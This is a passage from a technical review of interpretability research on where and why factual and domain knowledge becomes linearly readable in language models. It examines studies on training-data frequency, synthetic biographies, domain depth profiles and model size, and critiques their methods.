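Facts about countries also appear in text far more often than facts about most people's parents. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this difference in frequency explains why some relations are more linearly accessible than others. The study mainly used the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, whose developers released the training text and the tools to reconstruct the order in which each model was trained on it.

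They took 25 factual relations with about 10,000 different subjects and objects, and counted how often each subject appeared in the same training sequence as its object. They did this for eight checkpoints, copies of the model saved after training on between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens, and fitted new maps for each one. For GPT-J, they had only the final model and counted co-occurrences in whole documents. They mainly measured causality, because an early checkpoint that predicts the same token for every subject can have high faithfulness without having learned anything about the relation.

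Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average co-occurrence of subjects and objects, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone and 0.59 for object frequency alone. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once subjects and objects had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. These thresholds held at every stage of training, so a relation that had passed the threshold by 41 billion tokens very probably had a good map by then. OLMo-1B needed more co-occurrences than OLMo-7B, but three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

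Some relations below the frequency threshold also have good linear maps. The paper includes this caveat in its abstract but states in its conclusion that frequencies below the threshold will not produce a linear map.

Whether a model can answer a question correctly is related to, but separate from, whether the fact is linearly accessible. In the final OLMo-7B model, few-shot accuracy (accuracy when the prompt includes a few solved examples) and causality were within 11 percentage points of each other on average. Constellations were an exception, with a causality of 44% but an accuracy of 84%, even though a star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. This may be because many star names contain an abbreviation of the constellation, such as "Cnc" for Cancer in "rho01 Cnc", which could let a model work out the answer without having learned the fact.

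Merullo and colleagues could also fit the maps on subjects the model got wrong, without much loss of quality. A map therefore seems to capture how the model handles a relation in general, and its existence doesn't show that the model knows any particular fact.

#### Frequency or something that goes with it

Merullo and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes relations to become linearly accessible, because testing this would require training new models on altered text. Frequent relations differ from rare ones in many other ways, such as whether the answers are countries or people. The frequency thresholds also hold at early checkpoints, but this doesn't rule out these other differences as the cause, since the relations that pass a threshold early are about commonly mentioned things.

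They also tried the reverse, estimating frequencies from the quality of the maps. A regression fitted on OLMo placed an object's frequency in GPT-J's training text within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always predicting the average. For subject-object co-occurrence, the supposed cause of linearity, the figures were 76% and 57%. When the regression was fitted on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, the co-occurrence figures were 68% and 67%. The link between co-occurrence and linearity is therefore much clearer for averages over relations than for individual facts.

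Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker correlation with co-occurrence in OLMo 3 7B, at 0.46. The correlation with the frequency of the object alone was stronger, at 0.57. The studies are not directly comparable, because Rohweder and colleagues correlated ranks, measured faithfulness instead of causality, and counted co-occurrences within whole documents.

Comparing countries within one relation gives better evidence that frequency matters. OLMo 3 correctly named both the capital and the largest city for 22 countries. The map reproduced the capital for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset, but for only 5 of the 13 that Rohweder and colleagues added, which are rarer in text. The results for largest cities were the same. Because the relation and the kind of answer are constant, and the model answered correctly for every country, rarity is a plausible cause of the difference. But the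 sample is small, and rarer countries may also have names that are harder for a model to process.

### What the model associates with the subject

Rohweder and colleagues propose instead that a relation is linear if its answer is prominent among the things the model associates with the subject. To test this, they replaced the relation's prompt with "[name] is known for" and averaged the Jacobian over entities of the same type. They multiplied this average by a subject's hidden state to rank the whole vocabulary, then found where the model's answer to the original question ranked.

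In OLMo 3 7B, the typical rank of the answer correlated with a relation's faithfulness at 0.74, and at 0.78 after controlling for the number of subjects per object and the frequency of the answer tokens. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.42 and 0.69. The correlation depends heavily on the exact prompt. For Qwen3 8B, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 across different neutral prompts, and was higher with the plain logit lens, at 0.79.

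They conclude that linearity is largely a property of the subject's representation rather than of the relation. The ranking does not use the relation, but the score does, because it depends on where the relation's answer appears in that ranking. Linear maps also work for countries' capitals but poorly for the same countries' currencies, which could not happen if linearity depended on the subject alone. Linearity more plausibly depends on how strongly the model associates the subject with the relation's answer. Frequent co-occurrence could create such an association, so the two explanations are compatible.

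This approach also reveals cases where the model associates a name with the wrong entity. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top associations included "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit Henry Sobel, a Brazilian rabbi. For the star "rho01 Cnc", they included "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also refers to computer-controlled machine tools. In such cases, the fact may be unreadable at the subject because the name alone does not identify the right entity to the model.

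### Memorised but not accessible

Experiments with invented facts can separate the effect of a fact's frequency from the effect of how the text presents it. For a 2023 paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on these biographies alone, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

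In the basic version, each person had one biography, and the sentences always came in the same order. The model learned to reproduce the texts almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. But after fine-tuning, it correctly answered 9.7% of the questions about people in the test half. When the training data included five biographies per person, with different wordings and sentence orders, it correctly answered 96.6%.

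To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear classifiers to predict each attribute from the hidden state at six positions, one just before each attribute appears. The table shows the results for the employer at the first of these positions, where the text has given the person's name but none of the attributes:

| Training text for each person | Employer readable at the first position | Questions answered, all six attributes |
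|---|---|---|
| One biography | about 2% | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same order | 5.5% | 41% |
| One wording, five orders | 97.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings and orders | 99.9% | 96.6% |

Always guessing the most common employer would score 1.5%. With one biography per person, the score stayed near 1.5% until the position just before the employer, where it jumped to 99.5%. The model had apparently learned the employer as a continuation of all the preceding text, including the birth date, university and subject of study, instead of linking it to the name. The model produces the employer after the right text, so the fact is stored in the weights, but it is not linearly accessible at the person's name.

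For the employer, changing the order mattered more than changing the wording. This makes sense because a model can't rely on the university to predict the employer if the employer often comes first. Another experiment supports this explanation. When the birth date always preceded the birth city but the order otherwise varied, the birth city became much easier to predict once the birth date had appeared. Repeating the person's full name in every sentence also helped, raising the score for the employer at the first position to 53% even with one wording and a fixed order.

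#### Position, not depth

All of these classifiers take the last hidden layer as input, so the experiment compares token positions but not layers. It can't show whether varied text makes a fact readable at an earlier layer. It also doesn't rule out that the employer was readable at the name in a middle layer of the basic model but no longer readable by the last one, as happened with sports in GPT-J. This is less likely because the model still couldn't answer after fine-tuning adjusted all of its weights.

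The 99.5% result just before the employer's name is almost guaranteed, because the model predicts the name from that hidden state with its linear output matrix. The result at the first position is more informative, because the employer is still readable there in the models trained on varied text, even though the next word is usually something else.

Allen-Zhu and Li call their probes "nearly linear" because, besides a linear classifier, they train a small correction to the model's token embeddings, which the frozen layers then process. This makes the probe more flexible than an ordinary linear classifier. But the same probe failed on the model trained on one biography per person, so the added flexibility alone doesn't explain its success on other models.

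#### Why counting is not enough

In one run, a larger model read each person's single biography 1,350 times. Each name therefore appeared with its employer more often than the 1,000 times that OLMo-7B needed, but the model still could not answer questions about new people. The biography results suggest that the way a text presents a fact affects whether a linear map forms, though they come from much smaller models and a different measure. Merullo and colleagues had speculated that presentation has little effect. In ordinary text, a fact that appears a thousand times usually appears in many wordings and contexts, so part of the apparent effect of frequency may come from variety.

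Accessibility can also depend on text about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and left the original people with one biography each in a shuffled order. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about only the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, and probes found their attributes more directly linked to their names. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect. A model that has learned to attach attributes to some people's names apparently does the same for others, which a threshold based on each fact's own frequency would not explain.

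The timing of the questions matters too. When questions and answers about half of the people were in the training text from the beginning, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with one biography per person.

### Following facts from the training text

Real training text is much harder to search than invented biographies. Merullo and colleagues and Rohweder and colleagues both counted exact names, but a text may call the Buffalo Bills "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team", and "Buffalo" may also mean the city. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the entities throughout English Wikipedia and trained 12 models on it, with up to 1 billion parameters. Further down the search results, as few as 27% of the passages found by matching names were about the right entity, compared with over 97% of those found using the labels.

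Gottesman and colleagues' models answered 7.4% of PopQA questions overall, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together. The models also learned facts better when the text named the entities explicitly, which is consistent with the finding that repeating full names in the biographies helped. The researchers measured the models' answers, so their results don't show when the facts became linearly accessible.

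Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed OLMo-7B through 40 training checkpoints. Accuracy reached 0.8 after 104 billion tokens for a group of mostly location facts, but only after 293 billion for facts whose answer is a person's name. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that names take longer because the training text contains more prominent people than prominent places, which gives the model more candidates. The correct name was often among the ten most likely tokens well before it ranked first. The order, with locations before names, matches what Hernandez and colleagues found for linear maps, although the evidence here again concerns the model's answers.

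#### Entities seen once

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, went a step further and compared training text, hidden states and answers for the same facts. They searched the training text of OLMo 2 for entities, and wrote multiple-choice questions about the most frequent ones and about those that appeared exactly once. For each question, they recorded whether the model answered correctly, and trained a linear probe to predict this from its hidden states. They also used SAPLMA, another method that predicts correctness from hidden states. The table gives the scores in percent, with no solved examples in the prompt:

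| | Correct answers | Linear probe | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, frequent entities | 86.5 | 82.3 | 90.8 |
| 7B, entities seen once | 53.6 | 84.3 | 75.7 |
| 32B, frequent entities | 92.2 | 72.3 | 93.0 |
| 32B, entities seen once | 68.2 | 84.3 | 79.4 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the 7B model encodes rare facts but often fails to retrieve them, because a probe for correctness scores 84% on questions of which the model answers only 54% correctly. The probe's score shows that the hidden states carry information about the model's reliability, but it does not show that they contain the answers the model failed to give.

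Ye and colleagues caution that their measures are not directly comparable, so they rely on rankings instead. Rankings can't solve this, because they still compare predicting whether an answer is correct with giving the answer. The finding also depends on the method, since SAPLMA scored lower on rare entities than on frequent ones, as did the linear probe on the 7B model when the prompt included five solved examples.

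Random guessing would score 25%, so a score of 54% suggests that a model may retain some usable information from a single mention, although some correct options may be easy to guess from the question. Multiple-choice questions also test only whether the model can recognize the correct answer, so the subject's hidden state may not contain that answer in any linear form.

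## How depth profiles vary between subject domains

A text's field, such as medicine, law or physics, may be identifiable at one layer of a model while the field's facts become linearly accessible at another, so a domain may have a characteristic depth for each. A study that doesn't separate the two will mostly measure vocabulary.

### Subject features in Pythia

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, looked for nine school subjects inside the Pythia models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each hidden state x from a few directions in a learned dictionary:

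z = E x

x̂ = D top_k(z)

where top_k keeps the k largest numbers in z, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Each position in z is a feature, and the hope is that each feature stands for something a person could name. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels.

Sawmya and colleagues used 26,074 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Each input included all the answer options but did not indicate which was correct. They saved the hidden state at the last token of each input and fitted an autoencoder with 512 features and k = 1 to these states. Each question therefore activates exactly one feature, which in effect sorts the questions into groups.

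Another language model read the ten questions that most activated each feature and gave the feature a name, such as "Newton's Laws Applications" or "Warranty Types in Law". To check the name, the model then used it to judge which of ten further questions activated the feature. Sawmya and colleagues kept features with an F1 score above 0.9, which allows at most one mistake, and assigned them to the subjects whose names were closest in meaning to the features' names.

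These features respond to the field a question belongs to. The procedure does not depend on which option is correct, so the "Fatty Acid Transport" feature could respond to every question on that topic even in a model that answers them all incorrectly.

#### Early and late subjects

Sawmya and colleagues fitted the dictionary to the finished 12-billion-parameter model and applied it to earlier checkpoints. Some features for physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy were active from the first training steps. Those for history, biology, chemistry and business did not activate until about step 10,000. They suggest that the early subjects benefit from how often numerical and formal language appears in the training text.

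The number of features per subject explains the split at least as well. The five early subjects have 12 to 29 features each, and the four late ones have 3 to 7. A subject with more features is more likely to have at least one that fires by accident, even in a network that has learned almost nothing. History has only three: "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions". All three also count towards economics and philosophy, so the results can't show that history arrived later than either.

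The overall share of active features fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000. It seems more plausible that the model's hidden states temporarily moved away from the directions of the finished model than that the model lost and regained that much of its ability to tell subjects apart.

#### Silence in the middle layers

Features fitted at the last layer were strongly active in the first three layers, almost inactive in the middle of the network, and active again at the end. The philosophy signal stayed at a faint 3% to 4% until about layer 11, while the history and business signals disappeared after layer 3.

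The middle layers may still distinguish history from physics. Dictionaries fitted at layers 10 and 15 were most active around those layers, so the middle of the network has its own features in other directions. Unlike a fixed dictionary, a probe trained separately at each layer would adapt to this change.

Features that are active in early and late layers but not in between may partly track individual words. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* similarly found that word identity was hardest to read around mid-depth. However, token identity became harder to read again near the final layers, where the subject features returned most clearly, so the match is imperfect.

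#### The jump between 160 and 410 million parameters

In Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters, fewer than 5% of the features were active, compared with about 95% at 410 million. The increase occurred at the same model size for most subjects, although business became stable only above a billion parameters. Sawmya and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that models need a minimum capacity to store these concepts.

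Smaller models have shorter hidden states, so the researchers had to map them into the 12-billion-parameter model's space before applying its dictionary. They chose the rotation W that minimised

‖X_small W − X_12B‖

where each row of X holds the hidden state for one question. A rotation can turn the whole cloud of questions, but it can't change the angles between them. If a small model arranges the questions differently, the large model's features will fit it badly even if the small model separates the subjects well.

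The paper's own check suggests that this happened. The researchers compared the similarities between pairs of questions in each model with those in the largest model. The correlation was only 0.34 for the smallest model and rose sharply from 410 million parameters, the size at which the features appeared. On another measure, which compares overall structure, even the smallest model scored above 0.90. That score is hard to reconcile with an almost complete absence of subject information, though a few very large directions can dominate such a measure.

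There is another reason to doubt the capacity account. Every question has to activate one of the 512 features, so in the small models nearly all the questions must have activated the same handful of features, or ones that had failed the naming test. A simple word count would separate most physics questions from most history questions, so it would be surprising if a model with 160 million parameters could not. Fitting a new dictionary or a linear topic probe to each model would show whether capacity explains the jump. For now, the jump shows where the hidden states of the Pythia models begin to resemble those of the largest one.

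### Medicine in Llama 3.3 70B

Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, stayed within one field and tried to map its parts. They applied four methods to five models:

- Clustering: they compressed the hidden states with UMAP, a method that keeps similar points together, and measured how well known groups, such as drugs from one specialty, separated.
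- Saliency: they measured how strongly the loss on a medical answer depended on each layer's weights.
- Lesioning: they skipped one layer at a time and had GPT-4o grade the damage to the model's answer.
- Patching: they copied one layer's attention and MLP outputs between prompts with different answers.

Every clustering prompt is medical, so a model can't separate the groups just by recognising the field. To place atorvastatin with other heart drugs, it must have learned something about atorvastatin, or at least about drugs whose names end in "statin". This is much closer to domain knowledge than the Pythia features are.

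The table compares the resulting map of the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B with the layers where the groups were clearest. The silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a point's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no separation.

| Topic | Layers on the map | Layer with the clearest groups | Silhouette score there |
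|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 0–9 and 15–40 | 63 | 0.19 |
| Diseases | 0–5, possibly 27–37 | 58 | 0.16 |
| Drugs, by specialty | 15–45 | 78 | 0.19 |

Marinescu and colleagues conclude that the model processes most medical knowledge in its first half, yet all three topics cluster most clearly in the second half. The results differ because the map marks where the clustering score rises fastest, not where it peaks. The scores are also low, and the one for drugs has an uncertainty of 0.13.

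For the other three methods, the map marks layers that score above the 75th percentile. Roughly a quarter of layers will qualify whatever the scores are, so the map would show medical regions even if the measurements were noise. The methods also used different questions. For drugs, the lesioning prompt was about the side effects of metformin, while the saliency prompt was about which drug to use for high cholesterol. Disagreement between the methods is therefore hard to interpret, although agreement would be impressive.

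In patching, a score of 1 means the copied activations fully restored the answer, and 0 means they had no effect. For drug dosage, the best layer scored 2.64 in Llama and 7.33 in Qwen-32B, with a standard deviation of 12.29. These values suggest that the two prompts often produced nearly the same output before patching, which makes the ratio unstable.

Results from the other models don't support a fixed depth for medical knowledge either. In GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-32B, most of the analyses pointed to the second half of the network. The layer where clustering peaks is evidently a poor guide to where disease knowledge becomes readable, since Clinical Camel and Meditron, two medical models derived from Llama 2 70B, had almost the same best clustering score for diseases (0.15 and 0.16) but reached it at layers 10 and 52.

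#### The break at 18

Marinescu and colleagues also gave the models sentences such as "He is 20 years old", with ages from 1 to 100. At layer 37 of Llama 3.3 70B, the points for ages 17 and 18 were far apart, whether the sentence began with "he", "she" or "someone".

The prompt states the age, so reading it requires no stored knowledge. A linear fit to the compressed states recovered it almost perfectly at layer 3, and the average R² over all layers was 0.98. The prompt doesn't mention adulthood, so the gap at 18 suggests that the model has learned that this age matters, though apparently as a legal or social threshold rather than a medical one. UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so the size of the gap may be misleading.

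#### Editing medical facts

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, reached a similar conclusion about early layers by editing three models using 100 medical exam questions. Each edit changed one of four five-layer blocks, which in Llama 3.1 8B were layers 4–8, 11–15, 18–22 and 25–29. The earliest block worked best in all three models, with average scores of 0.433 to 0.583 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen2.5-7B, deep edits also scored above 0.40.

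Chen and colleagues infer from their editing results that models store medical knowledge in shallower layers than the middle ones where Meng and colleagues had placed general facts. This inference does not follow, because they kept only questions that the unedited model got wrong, and for most of these the model may have had no stored fact to locate. As in other editing studies, an edit can also work at a layer other than the one where the fact is stored.

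The medical editing experiments did not include general facts in the same models and blocks, so the contrast with other fields rests on different experiments. Counting from 0, layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3.1 8B lie at relative depths of 0.13 to 0.25, and the layers that researchers usually edit to change general facts in GPT-J, 3 to 8 of 28, lie at 0.11 to 0.29. The best depth for editing medical facts may therefore be about the same as for any other fact.

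### Right and wrong answers in three fields

Marín (2026) compared fields directly in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, using correctness as the label. The 300 questions cover financial compliance, medical protocols and transport, with 100 on each. One is whether a patient on warfarin should take aspirin or acetaminophen for a headache, and another is whether to drive or walk to a car wash 100 metres away.

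Marín ran each question once with the correct answer appended and once with an incorrect one, and trained probes to tell the two runs apart. Every question appears with both labels, so a question's field does not help predict the label. In six models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and StableLM families, probe accuracy started at chance, peaked at 0.74 to 0.85 and then fell 0.07 to 0.12 by the last layer. The peaks were at relative depths of 0.21 to 0.52.

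These probes pooled the three fields, so their peaks can't show whether medicine becomes readable before finance. Probes trained and scored within a single field reached a nearly perfect AUROC from the early middle layers onward in every model. Taken at face value, these scores show no difference between the fields in the depth at which they become readable.

#### Two scores that seem to conflict

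A nearly perfect AUROC within each field is hard to reconcile with an overall accuracy of 0.74 to 0.85. Part of the gap could arise because AUROC depends only on how well a probe ranks examples, while accuracy also requires a threshold that works in all three fields. A pooled probe must also use one set of weights for all three, which could lower its accuracy further.

The within-field scores may also have been measured on the training examples. Marín describes five-fold cross-validation for the pooled probes but mentions no held-out split within a field. Each field supplies only 200 hidden states, two per question, while even the narrowest of the six models has 2,048 dimensions. Cover's counting theorem implies that a linear probe could fit almost any labelling of so few points, so a nearly perfect training score would not be evidence that knowledge of the field is linearly accessible.

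The pooled accuracy may be too low, because when a question's two runs are split between the training and test sets, a probe that has memorised the question will predict the wrong label. Keeping both runs in the same fold would avoid this. Until someone does that, the pooled accuracy is the safer guide to how readable correctness is, and the within-field curves are poor evidence about depth.

#### Transfer between fields

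Marín then tested probes on fields they had not been trained on. At the final layer, AUROC was 0.80 to 0.96 for transfer between finance and medicine, but only 0.52 to 0.74 for transfer to or from transport. This result is stronger than the within-field one because the test fields were new to the probes and the pattern held in all six models.

Marín suggests that finance and medicine questions share a regulatory and numerical structure, but the published examples point to a simpler similarity, that the cautious option is correct in both. The correct answer for a retired investor is treasury bonds, because the alternative carries "significant default risk", and for a patient on warfarin it is acetaminophen, because aspirin "significantly increases bleeding risk". The correct answer to the transport question, about a car wash, doesn't depend on caution. A probe that detected caution could therefore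 transfer between finance and medicine and fail on transport without detecting any factual knowledge.

It is also unclear which token the probes read. Marín describes single-token answers, but the published examples are full explanations that end in a full stop. At the embeddings, the correct and incorrect runs had moved in the same direction from the question alone (a cosine similarity of 1.00). A shared full stop would produce this result, which would be very unlikely if the position held "aspirin" in one run and "acetaminophen" in the other. The probes may therefore have classified the explanation rather than the answer.

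#### No layer restores the answer

Marín also copied hidden states from the correct run into the incorrect one, one layer at a time. In LLaMA-2 13B, this recovered none of the correct answer's score on average. In Mistral 7B, it recovered 0.32 on the questions that required a domain rule, with a standard deviation of 0.96. Marín concludes that no single layer controls the outcome in these two models, but leaves open whether the mechanism is spread out or the method missed it.

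The second possibility deserves more weight. Near the output, the hidden state at the last position almost determines the next-token scores, so copying it from the correct run should restore the answer whatever the mechanism is. An effect near zero in late layers suggests that the copy went to the wrong position or did not take effect. Marín excluded a third model, StableLM-2 1.6B, because it recovered fully at every layer, including the first. If the runs differed in only one token, copying the state at that token should produce full recovery, although some of the model's scores were above 1, which does point to an error.

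### What training on a field changes

If knowledge of a field were concentrated in certain layers, further training on that field might change those layers most. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, trained GPT-2 XL further on papers about artificial intelligence and measured a version of Geva and colleagues' attributes rate, using the words that most often accompany terms such as "machine learning". The largest relative changes came in the early and middle layers. From about layer 30 of 48, the model shifted to predicting the next word, such as "is", which often follows "machine learning".

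When Sharma and colleagues went on to train the model on texts about culture, some of the gain disappeared. The loss appeared first in the middle layers and grew in later ones. In their description, forgetting begins where the model extracts attributes, and later layers amplify it.

Their measure rises as a model picks up vocabulary. A model that has read many AI papers will associate "machine learning" with more words from such papers, whether or not it has learned any new facts. Relative changes also tend to look largest where the starting value is small, as it often is in early layers. In a second test, on about 3,000 sentences cut off before a technical term, the pattern across layers depended on the measure used. The probability of the correct term changed markedly in both the early-to-middle and the later layers, but its rank improved markedly only in the later ones.

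Medical fine-tuning affects different layers in different model families. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, ran medical articles through three medical models and the models they were fine-tuned from, and recorded which MLP neurons were active. Few neurons changed. In Llama, the changes were concentrated in the final layers. In Qwen, they rose and fell throughout the network, and in Phi they spiked near the start. The medical Llama and Qwen models had also learned to follow instructions, so some of their changes may have nothing to do with medicine.

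Tanwar and colleagues argue that fine-tuning writes new knowledge mainly into the MLPs, because the changes to two of each MLP's three matrices lay mostly outside the directions those matrices already used. The matrices' shape alone could produce this result. In Llama 3 8B, these two matrices each map 4,096 inputs to 14,336 outputs, so their existing directions can cover at most 29% of the output space, and even a random change would lie mostly outside them. The third matrix has only 4,096 outputs, so its existing directions can cover the whole output space, and its changes lay almost entirely within them.

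They also found that the weight changes from medical training were orthogonal to those from training on mathematics or code. This is weak evidence that the fields occupy separate parts of the model, since two random directions in a space of billions of weights would also be nearly orthogonal.

#### Recognising jargon and understanding it

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested field recognition and knowledge separately. To test recognition, they had models decide whether a word in a clinical note was jargon, and to test knowledge, they had them choose a term's definition from five similar ones. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text.

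| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraMedical | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this word jargon? | 58.8% | 53.1% | 50% |
| Which definition is right? | 76.1% | 74.1% | 20% |

The medical model, UltraMedical, did no better than the other model on definitions and did worse at identifying jargon. On the jargon questions where only one model was right, UltraMedical made 368 errors, and in 367 of them it labeled an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", as jargon. Medical training had apparently made the model more likely to label a word as medical without improving its knowledge of what medical words mean.

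Keng and Sun then split each model's output into the direct contributions of its attention heads and MLPs. For definitions, the useful components were in layers 17 to 31 of both models, and the top four were the same in both. Removing the top 20 reduced accuracy to chance, while removing random components reduced it much less. They conclude that fine-tuning changed how much these components contribute but did not move the knowledge.

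The model may work out a definition before layer 17, even though the method points to layers 17 to 31. The method counts only what a component adds directly to the scores of the answer letters, A to E, so it would miss a component in layer 6 that supplied the meaning of "hydromyelia" to later layers. Keng and Sun acknowledge that their method misses such indirect effects, and that the fine-tuned model may differ in these effects.

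Some components seem to respond to technical language in general. Keng and Sun looked for components that ranked in the top 50 for both medical and materials-science jargon, but not for ordinary yes-or-no questions in the same format. They found nine, in layers 15 to 29. The best, a head in layer 20, had an accuracy of 0.769 on materials science but only 0.562 on medicine. These components distinguish specialised words from common ones, which is a more general ability than recognising medical language or knowing medical facts.

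### Word frequency, answer format and difficulty

None of these studies matches its fields closely enough to isolate the effect of field. Frequency is an obvious alternative explanation. Sawmya and colleagues suggest it for business terms, and relations whose subjects and objects often appear together tend to have better linear maps, whatever their topic. A fair test would compare common drugs with equally common companies.

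Fields also differ in the kinds of words they use. *LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026) applied the logit lens to 2,500 sentences from news, science, fiction, social media and code. The average layer at which the correct token's rank settled differed by 5.9 layers between the easiest and hardest parts of speech. In the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B, scores for function words such as "the" rose most at layers 5 to 10, while scores for nouns, verbs and adjectives rose most at layers 12 to 18.

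Fields can appear to differ in depth only because they contain different mixes of word types. Suppose that one type of word settles at layer 12 and another at layer 18 in every field. A field in which 70% of the words are of the later type will average layer 16.2, and one in which 40% are will average 14.4. The gap of 1.8 layers would come entirely from the mix of words, not from either field's facts. The same arithmetic applies to the answers a probe predicts, if one field's answers are mostly names and another's are mostly numbers.

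Answer format can also shift the apparent depth. Keng and Sun's method favours late layers because the model has to answer with a letter. Sawmya and colleagues took vectors from the end of a list of options, while Marinescu and colleagues clustered short statements about a patient. Layer numbers are hard to compare across studies that extract vectors so differently, as with the word properties that Tikhomirova and Wulff tested.

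Differences in difficulty also affect comparisons between domains. If a model answers fewer questions correctly about law than about geography, probe accuracy will be lower for legal facts, and a fixed accuracy threshold will make them appear to become accessible at a later layer. Comparing only facts that the model answers correctly would reduce this effect.

Bouwens covers the widest range of categories, with 16 in four models, but they are kinds of task, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, rather than subjects. A probe could tell them apart by the wording of the prompts. With so few categories, the study had a good chance of detecting agreement between two models only if their orderings correlated at about 0.65 or more, so it could have missed moderate agreement on which categories come first.

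Facts within one field can differ from each other more than these studies suggest that whole fields differ. Rohweder and colleagues' linear maps worked much better for countries' capitals than for their currencies, though both are geographic facts. A test of whether medical knowledge becomes accessible at its own depth would therefore need to compare similar relations, such as a drug's maker and a car's maker. It would use names of similar frequency and length, the same sentence and token position, and only facts that the model knows. If the curves for drugs and cars still rose at different layers in several models, the field would be a reasonable explanation for the difference.

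## How small and large models differ

A large model may know more facts than a small one, and a probe may read them more accurately. The facts may also become readable at a different relative depth or at a different absolute layer, and the claim that larger models have facts "earlier" can mean either. Suppose that a company's owner becomes readable at layer 8 of a 16-layer model such as Llama-3.2-1B, a relative depth of 0.5. In an 80-layer model such as Llama 3 70B, it might become readable at any of these layers:

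| Layer of 80 | Relative depth | Compared with layer 8 of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.10 | Same layer, smaller relative depth |
| 20 | 0.25 | Later layer, smaller relative depth |
| 40 | 0.50 | Later layer, same relative depth |

Layer 20 is later than in the smaller model by layer number, but earlier as a fraction of the model's total depth. We would expect layer 8 if recalling the owner takes a fixed number of steps, and layer 40 if the larger model spreads the same work over all its layers.

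### Larger models know more facts

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured how recall depends on model size. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change (about 1.2 million published works) to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas (32 works). A verification service scored each reference against bibliographic databases, and a language model scored its relevance. Recall quality is the product of the two scores and ranges from 0 to 1. In a check against human raters, the service matched 94% of their ratings and never passed a fabricated reference as real. One of the researchers co-founded the service, so the others carried out the check.

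For 16 models from four families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. The formula predicts these scores:

| Works on the topic | 1B | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
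| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Size alone explains only 42% of the variance and the number of works another 18%, and models of the same size can differ by as much as 0.23. But larger models clearly recall more facts, and the facts they add are rarer. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

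This affects depth profiles because most studies test every model on the same list of facts. Suppose that a true-or-false probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 over the first half of the layers for facts a model knows, and stays at 0.5 for all others. Overall accuracy then reaches 0.6 at a relative depth of 0.42 in a smaller model that knows 30% of the list, and at 0.14 in a larger model that knows 90%. Facts seem to become readable three times as early in the larger model, although the known facts follow the same curve in both. The centre of mass would be the same in both models because it does not use a fixed threshold.

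A larger model can know more facts than a smaller one without those facts being easier to read with a probe. In the mythology study by Chelombitko and colleagues, the probe did equally well on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.6-27B, although the larger model could write more of the names.

### Why probes usually score higher on larger models

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for places and dates were more accurate in larger Llama-2 models. Marín found that peak accuracy in the Llama family rose from 0.74 at 1 billion parameters to 0.78 at 3 billion and 0.85 at 13 billion. Several factors other than better representations could produce such a trend.

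Small and large models differ in how many facts they know. Ravfogel and colleagues found that probes for facts about people did slightly better on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B than on Llama-3.2-1B. On T-REx, where they tested each model only on facts it knew, the larger models had no advantage. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests used different facts and read the subject's tokens differently. The set of known facts also varied by model, and the larger models' sets probably included more obscure facts, which may be harder for a probe to read.

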